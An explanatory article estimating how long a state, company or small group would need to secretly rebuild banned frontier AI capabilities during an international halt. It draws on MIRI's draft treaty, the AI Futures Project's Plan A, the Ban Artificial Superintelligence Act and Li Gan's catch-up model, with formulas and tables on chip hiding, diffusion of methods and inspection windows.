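# How quickly banned AI capabilities could be rebuilt in secret

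## What a secret rebuild involves and how its time is measured

Since 2025, researchers and lawmakers have drafted bans, meaning rules that would forbid AI development above a stated level. A halt is the period during which a ban has stopped development at the frontier, the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached. The published research and most of the people who did it would remain during a halt, as would the chips unless governments also collected them. A state, a company or a small group could therefore try to regain the forbidden capabilities in secret.

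Whether anyone can enforce a ban depends largely on how long a secret rebuild would take and how soon others would notice. If a rebuild takes three years and inspectors usually find one within a year, other governments have time to respond, and a state that complies runs little risk. If a rebuild takes four months, a compliant state may learn of the violation only after losing its position, which gives it a reason to cheat first. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan makes this the central test of any pause between rival powers, arguing that mutual restraint is safe only if each country can act in time when the other secretly advances.

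Estimates of how long a secret rebuild would take range from a few months to several decades. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement, but much of it comes from people timing different things.

### The proposals that make the question practical

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, published a draft treaty. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and research. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to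 2040.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Firms would then have to submit plans before developing a system and win approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from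 Sanders's office. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would seek agreements to prevent its development elsewhere.

The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Del Schlangen points out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill's sponsors describe current models as able to automate research. If Schlangen reads the text correctly, the Act would outlaw capabilities that already exist, so a violator would only have to rebuild them.

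### How developers make a frontier model

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. A frontier model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them. The developer starts with more or less random values and feeds in data, mostly text and code at first. After each batch of data, a program adjusts every weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. This process is called a training run, and at the frontier it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without training it again, using far fewer chips than the training took.

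Methods matter as much as the more visible ingredients, chips and data. They include the design of the network, the mixture of data, the order of the training stages, hundreds of settings, and the software that keeps thousands of chips working in step. Developers publish some of this knowledge and keep some of it secret. Some has never been written down because it is tacit knowledge, skill that engineers pick up by doing the work. Relatively few people can push the frontier of AI forward.

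Developers find their methods largely by experiment, and experiments use the same chips as everything else. Gan divides a lab's computing power among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and safety research. In his model, he assumes that a lab at full speed puts half its capacity into the second. A developer that has lost its methods needs computing power for the experiments that lead up to a big training run, as well as for the run itself, which is commonly pictured as the whole rebuild.

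Chips and methods can partly replace each other. Algorithmic progress, meaning new methods that reach the same capability with less computing power, has steadily raised what a given number of chips can produce. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training.

### Regaining an old level and reaching a new one

Rebuilding means regaining a capability that existed before the halt. The violator knows that the goal is achievable and roughly what kind of system achieves it, and can often test its work against published results. A violator trying to advance past the old frontier has none of that assurance. It may need one more round of the usual methods, or an idea that nobody has had yet.

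Published estimates of six months and fifteen years can both be right because they measure different tasks. Many of the estimates concern the second task. Plan A's ten years are a delay in the arrival of superintelligence. A contributor to the scenario, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, guessed that heavy limits on the supply of computing power might delay it by 15 to 30 years. Scher and colleagues give figures for the first task. They write that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They add that the time from the current frontier to superintelligence is unclear.

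Which of the two tasks violates the ban depends on where the ban sets its limit. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on enforceable pauses, mentions two ways to freeze development at today's frontier. Each company could be held at its present level, or companies that are behind could be allowed to catch up with the leader and then stop. Under the second rule, a company that is behind could legally match the old frontier, and only going past it would break the ban. MIRI's draft is much stricter. It caps new training below the scale of several existing models, so a project would break the cap well before matching the old frontier.

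### Who would be rebuilding, and with what

A state is the most capable of the possible violators. It can requisition chips, assign staff, supply electricity and use secrecy laws to protect the work. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that the Chinese and American governments could probably build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than any outsider. An established company starts with a trained team, working code and a data centre, but it operates under a government that has to be either deceived or complicit, and with a complicit government the project is in effect a state's. A small group has to find nearly everything. MIRI's draft takes aim at such groups by forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites. (H100e expresses computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, and 16 of those cost about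 $500,000 in 2025.)

What the violator still has on the first day matters at least as much as who the violator is. If someone kept the weights, the project needs only a copy of the file and enough chips to run it. If the weights are gone but the methods are known, it has to train a model again using those methods. If some of the methods were secret, it must rediscover them by experiment or hire people who remember them. If inspectors have also removed the chips, it must obtain hardware before it can do much else.

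Proposals mix these conditions, so an estimate of rebuild time is hard to use unless it states its starting condition. MIRI's draft would let people keep using current AI, so the weights would survive, but the chips would move to places where inspectors could watch them. Plan A calls for open research, which would leave the methods widely known. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit possession, which would push towards deleting the weights of covered systems. A deletion order does little about an open-weight model, though, because anyone can download the weights and many people already have.

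### Four measures of time

Replication lag is the time between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it. If a follower matches a leader's capability six months later, the lag is six months. People can measure this lag today, while both developers are still advancing.

Now the leader halts and the follower carries on in secret. The time it needs to reach the stationary frontier is its catch-up time. The obvious guess is six months again, and the figure from Scher and colleagues for an American pause is about that long. Gan argues that it should be longer, because a follower moves forward in two ways. It does research of its own, at speed *a*. It also benefits from diffusion, the passage of methods and knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops, the gap narrows, and there is less and less left to learn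 from it. With a starting gap *G*, and with *u* = *δG*/*a* as the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, the catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

and it exceeds the original lag by a factor of (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*. When diffusion is negligible the factor is 1 and the obvious guess holds. When *u* is about 3.9, so that diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, the factor is 2 and six months become twelve.

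However, Gan took the twelve-month figure from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to the amount of diffusion it implies, so the figure is an input to the formula rather than a result. The formula does show that the follower's time depends heavily on that amount. If a ban cut off all diffusion on the first day, the same follower would progress only through its own research, at a fifth of its former speed, and would need about 29 months.

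Other assumptions shorten the time. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause, because he expects the world to keep installing chips. A follower that complies for a year and then cheats needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that complies for two years needs only 5.7. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, less than the lag, because it repeats the leader's work with more chips than the leader had at the time. A treaty that froze the stock of chips would remove most of this effect.

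The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear diplomacy. The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran at least one year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time* applies the term to AI, where it means the time a capable violator needs to get from what a ban permits to what it is meant to prevent. The leader has a breakout time too, although it has nobody to catch up with. In Gan's scenario, a leader working at full speed needs 18 months to go from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

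The response window is the catch-up or breakout time minus the time a response takes. The table follows Gan's scenario for a 36-month pause, with the added assumption that the leader needs two months to restart its own programme.

| Month | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | The leader passes the level where the follower will stand at month 0 | Replication lag: 6 months |
| 0 | The leader halts, and the follower continues in secret | |
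| 10 | Last date on which discovery still leaves time to restart | Response window: 10 months |
| 12 | The follower reaches the old frontier | Catch-up time: 12 months |
| 36 | The pause ends and the leader restarts | |
| 39.6 | The leader surpasses human scientists in every field, ahead of the follower | The follower's breakout time to this level: more than 39.6 months |

The last row shows that regaining the old frontier can be much faster than advancing beyond it. The follower regains the old frontier in a year. It then has no one left to learn from and moves at about 13 percent of the pace the leader would manage from the same position. More than two years later, it still hasn't reached the next milestone. How serious its first year of cheating was depends on what a country can do with a temporary lead.

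A fixed inspection standard can go out of date because the window shrinks as computing power grows. In Gan's example, a follower starts to cheat at month 12 and catches up 8.6 months later. Inspectors who find the project ten months after it starts have met a one-year standard but are still too late.

### The steps within a rebuild

Gan's follower already has its chips installed and its staff at work. Many covert projects would first have to gather chips and people and recover the methods before they could start training.

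The early steps can overlap. One team can look for hardware while another recruits, and the first engineers can begin reconstructing methods on a few chips long before the main cluster is ready. The full training run can't start until there is both a cluster and a working recipe. The total time is therefore roughly the time needed to get the cluster ready or the time needed to recruit people and reconstruct methods, whichever is longer, plus the time spent on training, including any failed runs.

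Suppose the chips take six months to obtain, recruitment takes two, methods five and training four. Done one after another, these steps would take 17 months. If the chips are obtained during recruitment and the work on methods, the project takes 11 months, with seven for recruitment and methods and four for training. The chips are then ready a month before they are needed, so an export control that delayed them by one month would not delay the project, and one that delayed them by six months would delay it by five.

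Whether learning the methods or getting the hardware takes longer depends on what a group starts with. A group that already has the model's weights can skip both the methods and the training, and needs only the chips to run the model. An experienced company whose chips inspectors have taken away could begin training as soon as it had hardware again. For a small group with neither experience nor hardware, both take a long time, and shortening one does little unless the other is shortened too.

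## The view that it would take months

A state that keeps its chips and engineers can skip most of the steps in rebuilding banned AI capabilities. Researchers have published most of the methods, the runners-up are only months behind the leader, and everybody now knows that the capabilities can be built. Several people reject bans on these grounds. Their reasons apply mainly to regaining the old frontier, and much less to going past it.

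### Public methods and close followers

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), the physicist Steven Koonin argues that governments can't limit AI development worldwide. Anyone can buy or rent chips and read about the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), training on human feedback, and the scaling laws that predict how capable a model will be. Nuclear weapons need materials and plants that inspectors can find, but for AI, Koonin writes, "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice".

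Koonin's argument holds for a capable model but is doubtful for a frontier one. The example Koonin gives is a model trained on rented chips with 70 billion weights, well below frontier size. Chips are also sold openly only because governments allow it, and a ban could change that. Koonin does not estimate how many months a rebuild would take.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the formula for powerful AI was "incredibly simple" and that if one company didn't build it, others would do so "nearly as fast". But he also proposed slowing autocracies by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. Both claims can be true if the formula is easy to follow but the hardware is hard to get. A rival with enough chips would then need months, while one without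 them would need years.

Amodei has since become more open to slowing AI development. By September, he and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that it needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December Amodei supported a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and warned against the United States delaying alone. A one-sided pause is dangerous mainly if the other side can catch up soon.

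Critics have raised this objection since the proposals first appeared. In 2023, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* described a national halt as "unenforceable, and easily circumvented", and *AI pause will likely backfire* predicted that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, even some groups that favour an international slowdown think it unworkable for now, because the United States could not make sure China had slowed too. The article disputes their reasoning.

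Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by "several months or more". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, put the American lead at about four to eight months and estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger American models, and a halt would stop the supply of new American algorithms and models.

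### What it is worth to know that something can be done

A team repeating a known success can raise money more easily than the first team could, because backers already know the project is possible. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and would be worth $3 billion if it worked. If the chance of success is one in five, the expected return is $600 million, and a sensible backer would refuse. After another team has succeeded, the chance might be four in five, which would raise the expected return to $2.4 billion.

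The second team also has fewer approaches to try. Suppose five approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each takes four months to test. The first team, trying them one at a time, needs 12 months on average, while a team that knows which one worked needs four. When a training run fails, the second team can look for its own mistake instead of wondering whether the approach is hopeless.

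A related argument is that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) support it in *The future of AI is already written* with many cases of people independently inventing the same thing at about the same time. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the world first had enough computing power to train a GPT-4-level model around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years after the hardware allowed it, with no earlier success to copy. Someone repeating the work ought to need less time.

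However, the two years start only when the chips are available, which a ban could prevent by removing them. Barnett and colleagues also concede that bans can delay a technology, though they don't say for how long. One of their examples is human cloning, which nobody has developed in the generation or so since it became feasible. They regard a generation as too short a test because cloning, unlike AI, offers no quick advantage. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects their determinism and thinks people can still influence which technologies come first. This disagreement matters less than it seems to for the length of a rebuild, because even an inevitable technology can arrive thirty years late.

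An existence proof saves more time the more developers doubted the result beforehand. If the formula is as simple as Amodei says, developers already expected larger models to work, so seeing one work removes only a little doubt. Most of the work of a rebuild would then be getting chips, choosing hundreds of settings and making the software run, and another developer's success helps with those only if that developer has explained how they did it. An existence proof also helps only with capabilities that had already been reached before the ban.

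### Why catching a halted leader takes longer than the lead

The catch-up formula that Gan uses comes from a short derivation. Each month the follower closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap *G* through its own research and a fixed share *δ* of what remains through diffusion. Once the leader stands still, the gap therefore changes at the rate

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δG*)

With a starting gap of *G*₀, the gap after *t* months is

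*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*

Setting this to zero and solving for *t* gives *T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, with *u* = *δG*₀/*a*.

The lead in months comes from the period before the halt. A follower that was keeping pace moved at *a* + *δG*₀ a month, so it was *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀) months behind. For a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, both equations hold only if *u* is about 3.9 and *δ* is about 0.133. Calling the starting gap 100 points, the follower's year goes like this:

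| Months after the halt | Gap left | Points per month from own research | Points per month from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower covers 69 points in the first six months and needs another six for the last 31. At its original speed of 16.7 points a month, it would have covered all 100 in six months.

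Without diffusion, the same follower would need 29 months, which is *G*₀/*a*, or equivalently *u*/*δ*. That figure is much less certain than the twelve months it comes from. The AI Futures Project gave the lead as a range, and Gan calculates the share of progress that diffusion must supply at each end of it. The last column below extends the calculation to a follower with no diffusion.

| Lead before the halt | Catch-up time assumed | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time without diffusion |
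|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 94% | 67 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 80% | 29.5 months |
| 8 months | 12 months | 58% | 19 months |

The closest follower takes longest on its own because a follower that stays only four months behind a moving leader, yet needs a year to catch a stationary one, must be getting nearly everything from the leader. The result is just as sensitive to the judgement of how long catching up takes. If the lead stays at six months, the time without diffusion falls to about 14 months when catching up takes nine months instead of twelve, and rises to more than eight years when it takes eighteen.

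### What happens as computing power grows

The constant-speed version leaves out the growth of computing power during the pause and the contribution of more capable AI models, both of which speed up research. In the full model, Gan assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so sixteen times as many chips after two years means four times the research capacity. When the full model is fitted to the same six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

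The fall in catch-up time during a pause barely depends on the general speed of AI progress. When Gan doubled the time the leader needs to get from automated coding to surpassing human scientists, the catch-up time after two years of compliance rose from 5.74 to 5.80 months.

The table compares this follower with others that also start six months behind. Gan reports the first row and the last two. The other three come from putting different values into the same equations. "Frozen" means that nobody adds chips after the pause begins.

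| Follower | Cheats from the start | Cheats after 12 months | Cheats after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's follower | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| The same, chips frozen | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| The same, no diffusion | 20.3 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| The same, no diffusion and chips frozen | 38.7 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| Half the leader's computing power, no diffusion | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| The leader's computing power, no diffusion | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

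If governments ended all diffusion but let data centres keep growing, they would delay a follower that cheated at once by eight months, and one that waited two years by only two months. Freezing the chips instead would cause a short delay if the follower cheated at once and a long one if it waited. Doing both would add more than two years whenever the cheating started, which takes the estimate out of the range of months. Slowing diffusion without ending it achieves little. When Gan halves the rate, catch-up time from the start of the pause rises only from 12 months to 14.9.

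The last two rows are the strongest form of the months view. A rival with half the leader's computing power needs no help from the leader to close a six-month gap in six months, so secrecy about methods would not slow it. In Gan's model a near-equal can regain the old frontier before an annual inspection comes round. (How much monitoring would deter such a rival, and for how long an agreement could hold, is a separate part of Gan's paper and belongs with enforcement.)

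### How far to trust the numbers

All of these results rest on two judgements by the AI Futures Project, the four-to-eight-month lead and the one-year catch-up. The project gave both in a single sentence, without a derivation, and Gan calls them illustrative. Nobody has measured the 81 percent, which is what diffusion would have to supply if both judgements were right.

The fitted follower may be too weak. Its own research is worth what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would produce, which by Gan's square-root rule is 13 percent of the leader's research pace. In *Why America Wins*, an older scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States has five times China's computing power, yet China is only three to six months behind because it gathered most of its chips into one national effort. By Gan's rule, a fifth of the leader's chips should yield about 45 percent of the leader's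 pace. The lower figure could be right if China uses its chips badly or export controls leave it with fewer than a fifth, but the estimate of a year could also be too long. In a case Gan gives that is close to the 45 percent figure, the follower does research at 42 percent of the leader's pace, gets the rest from diffusion, and catches up in 7.6 months.

Theft could shorten the time much further. Gan's equation assumes that capabilities spread gradually, so it doesn't account for a follower that steals the weights of the leader's model and has the old capability as soon as it can run the model. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against state intelligence services.

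Other simplifications make the estimate too short for a covert project. Gan treats the follower as a whole national programme that runs at full strength when it cheats, and hiding doesn't slow it down. A real state under inspection would probably have only the chips and staff it could hide. The AI Futures Project based the original judgement on a scenario in which the United States halts while China races on openly, so it didn't involve hiding.

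The equation is unreliable for a small group because its diffusion term doesn't depend on how many chips the follower has. Under the equation, a follower with almost no chips would still close half the gap in six and a half months and 90 percent of it in under two years. That may be a fair approximation for a country with large data centres, which can use a new method as soon as it learns of it. But a dozen engineers with 16 chips could read every paper the leader published and still be unable to train the model.

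So "months" is a reasonable estimate for a major power that was close behind at the halt, kept its data centres and could keep learning from the leader. The AI Futures Project doesn't extend its one-year figure to a ban that covers everyone. In the same post, it writes that a pause by the United States alone would gain about a year, and that international agreements could gain "years and potentially decades".

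## The view that it would take many years if chips and research are controlled

The estimates in months assume that the violator keeps its data centres. If inspectors find nearly all of the world's AI chips and watch what their owners do with them, a covert project has only the chips it hid, and its research should become very slow. The AI Futures Project and MIRI have each based a plan on this reasoning, though the AI Futures Project would publish almost all AI research and MIRI would forbid much of it. Their estimates are mostly of how long it would take to reach superintelligence, not to rebuild banned capabilities.

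### Why both plans start with chips

AI progress depends on computing power, data and methods. Anyone who has the data and methods can easily copy them, but chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, house and power. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) therefore considered computing power a particularly effective place for governments to intervene, since they can detect, withhold and measure it.

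The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Scher and colleagues write that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them. Inspectors at a few factories could count nearly every new chip, and they would find most of the old ones through sales records. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100e is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

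Such a count limits how many chips a covert project can have. To turn that limit into years, one also has to estimate how much a chip shortage slows research.

### How much China could hide under Plan A

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes Plan A, in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declare them first. Within a year, investigators account for the chips of every company with more than about 2,800 H100e, worth roughly $18 million by then. They fail to trace about 1 percent of the computing power sold. They later find half of that using satellite images, and the two governments offer cash and amnesty to whoever holds the rest.

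New training stops for the first year, while existing models keep running. Companies then resume training in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. The number of chips keeps growing throughout. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that its members were "not exactly de-growthers".

The group's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that if China began a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China carries out the diversion competently and that the United States does the same with its side of Plan A.

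The scenario assumes about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e. The group's median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project. In one branch of the scenario, a Chinese project has about 500,000 H100e.

The 200 million figure is itself a forecast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the group's previous scenario, projected 100 million H100e by December 2027, with the total growing by a factor of 2.25 each year. Another year at that rate gives 225 million. The two figures are close, but they come from the same group.

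### Why one year of work might take more than ten

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, gives the best-known version of the result. Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 percent and used it to train the most dangerous AI it could, an intelligence explosion would still be "somewhere north of a decade" away. (In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI so quickly that capabilities leap ahead within months or a few years.)

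One reader of the scenario was baffled that the covert project would take more than ten years to do one year of work. In the branch where nobody slows down, companies reach superintelligence about a year after the date when Plan A takes full effect. The covert project seems to need until about 2044, even though it can read nearly all the research that everyone else publishes.

A co-author replied that progress depends heavily on computing power, and the covert project has very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100e would otherwise go to AI research, so a project with 500,000 has about one two-hundredth of that research capacity.

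The group uses its own models to estimate how long a delay this shortage would cause. Gan's square-root rule for research capacity offers a rough check. Under this rule, a project with a two-hundredth of the chips works at about a fourteenth of the speed, so a year of work takes about 14 years. However, this compares the project with all the AI research in the world, which is split among rival companies that partly duplicate each other's work. The last column of the table compares the covert project with a single leading developer that has a fifth of the total.

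| Hidden chips (H100e) | Share of world total | Years needed for one year of the whole world's research | Years needed for one year of a leading developer's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 22 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 6.0 | 2.7 |

By this rule, "north of a decade" fits the 500,000-chip branch better than Alexander's 1.5 percent, which would be 3 million H100e. The longer estimate could still be right. Training stops in 2029, perhaps two years before companies would otherwise have reached superintelligence, so the covert project may have two years of work to do. A shortage of chips may also slow the project more than the square root implies, because a project with few chips can't run many copies of its own AI researchers.

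Chips also wear out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that they last about five years. At that rate, a covert project lasting 14 years would have to replace all its chips at least twice, from factories that inspectors were watching.

The group acknowledges that the question is unsettled. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they have since asked other researchers to improve the analysis.

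### The decade is not the time needed for a rebuild

Under Plan A, a covert project has little to rebuild. Existing models stay in use, and companies publish their methods, so dozens of other companies legally catch up with the frontier. The decade is a breakout time, meaning the time a covert project would need to reach an intelligence explosion, which no developer had reached before the halt.

The same hidden chips would be more than enough to repeat a training run from 2025. Researchers measure the size of a run in operations, the individual arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 500,000 H100s would need about half an hour. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which those 500,000 chips could perform in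 a little over two hours. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take them a little over three weeks.

These times assume that all the chips run as one cluster, which would be hard to arrange in secret. They also leave out the experiments and failed runs before a successful one. Still, methods and engineering would delay a project of the size Plan A considers much more than the final run would. Such a project might regain an old capability within months and still be more than a decade from superintelligence.

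### Whether published research would help the covert project

Plan A's openness seems to help anyone who is cheating. Plan A accepts that methods will leak and tries to limit how much there is to leak. It would have regulators steer companies towards getting better results from larger training runs, with fewer advances in method. The reason, given in one reply, is that "algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't." Plan A adds that some advances are hard to pass on even when they are public, such as huge libraries of practice tasks for training models, software designed around particular hardware, and methods that only work at large scale. But the scenario concedes that a new approach to building AI would go straight to any covert projects, and that nobody could take it back.

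The plan's success therefore depends on governments holding back progress in methods for years. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that they could, imagining a small, overstretched regulator that spends months negotiating over a single suspicious training technique while companies elsewhere copy it. The commenter guessed that regulation would slow progress by no more than half. Compulsory publication was also meant to discourage companies from looking for new methods, since they couldn't keep them to themselves. On a podcast, a host objected that the freedom to publish attracts researchers. According to a commenter who quoted the exchange, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found this compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

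Having few chips guarantees that a covert project will be slow only if methods improve little or not at all. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If regulation halved that pace and the covert project could use everything that others publish, the same result would take 243 times fewer operations after ten years. The project's 500,000 H100e could then do training that would have required about 120 million at the start, more than the whole world was expected to use for AI research in 2029. This is an upper limit, since some methods would not transfer.

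Alexander wants Plan A to achieve its purpose before the same trend makes a university's hardware powerful enough to train a dangerous AI. After that, rival governments can no longer rely on counting chips, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Alexander expects this to take a few decades at most.

### MIRI's treaty would restrict research as well

For MIRI, the threefold trend is a reason to restrict research as well as chips. The draft treaty sets its limits on training in operations:

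| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and ask permission before moving any chips. Large data centres could keep their location and owners but would have inspectors on site. Smaller owners might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

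The limit of 16 chips comes from the two-year figure above. A group that stayed below it would have to run its chips nonstop for two years to reach the forbidden scale of training, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year to give the same protection, to fewer than two after two years, and to less than a single H100 after three. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

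The draft would therefore forbid research that advances frontier AI or makes the treaty harder to verify. Above the monitoring threshold, developers could use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a training run, they would have evidence of forbidden research.

How well research restrictions work depends partly on how many people must be monitored. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) gives a range from thousands, counting only the technical staff of frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone employed by AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure. Governments could interview many people in a group that size, and interviews are one of the 28 ways of checking compliance that Scher lists.

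Most of these people would also not risk prison by breaking a ban, and investors would leave. Scher expects total effort on frontier research to fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. The AI Futures Project makes a similar guess in Plan S, a version of the scenario with an indefinite halt. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower.

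Progress may fall by less than research effort does. If progress were proportional to effort, the threefold improvement that used to take one year would take 10 to 100 years. If it were proportional to the square root of effort, because the first researchers work on the best ideas, the same improvement would take only 3 to 10 years, and MIRI's limit on chips would have to be lowered far sooner.

The estimate also covers the whole world, whereas a covert state project could gather much of the remaining talent in one place. Fear of prison wouldn't deter researchers whose own government had asked them to do the work. Scher's figure is more useful for judging what companies and small groups would do than what a determined state would do.

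### Whether a covert project could recreate forbidden methods

One reader of Plan A asked what would stop a covert project from rediscovering the methods everyone else had agreed not to pursue. The reader assumed that running a human brain takes about a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. The 1.5 million H100e in the group's median estimate would then match more than a million brains. If an algorithm as efficient as the brain exists and the project finds it, a shortage of chips would hardly matter.

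Scher's paper supports part of this objection. Many new methods began in experiments so small that inspectors could not realistically find every cluster that could run them. But ideas that work in small tests often fail in large ones, and the benefits of some important methods change with the scale of training. A covert project would therefore need many more chips to learn which of its ideas were worth using. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on scale in this way.

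This answer is a stronger defense of MIRI's treaty than of Plan A, because a group with 16 chips can't run large tests, while a state with 500,000 hidden H100e can run many. It also assumes that such tests will remain necessary, which would stop being true if someone found a different kind of AI that needed far less computing power. Scher and colleagues say that limits on chips would not be robust against such a discovery, and give this as another reason to restrict research.

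AI systems that can do research themselves weaken the case further. Scher writes that most AI research now needs both human experts and chips. Once AI is good enough at the work, research will need only chips, and inspectors will learn much less from watching tens of thousands of people. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. MIRI's draft is meant to stop development before that point. If it came into force later, anyone with enough hidden chips could use the models it still allows in place of human researchers, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem to solve.

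### What happens if a state stops hiding

Both plans leave very large numbers of chips in existence. Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI could speed up its own development, has criticised Plan A for piling up what he calls "dry tinder". The plan adds huge amounts of computing power but keeps most of it away from the research that leads to superintelligence. If the deal broke down, the owners of that computing power could quickly redirect it to this research.

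In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100e by 2034, 300 times as many as at the start of 2029. If companies devote the same share of their chips to research as before, the square-root rule implies that research would move about 17 times as fast, so a year of 2029's research would take three weeks.

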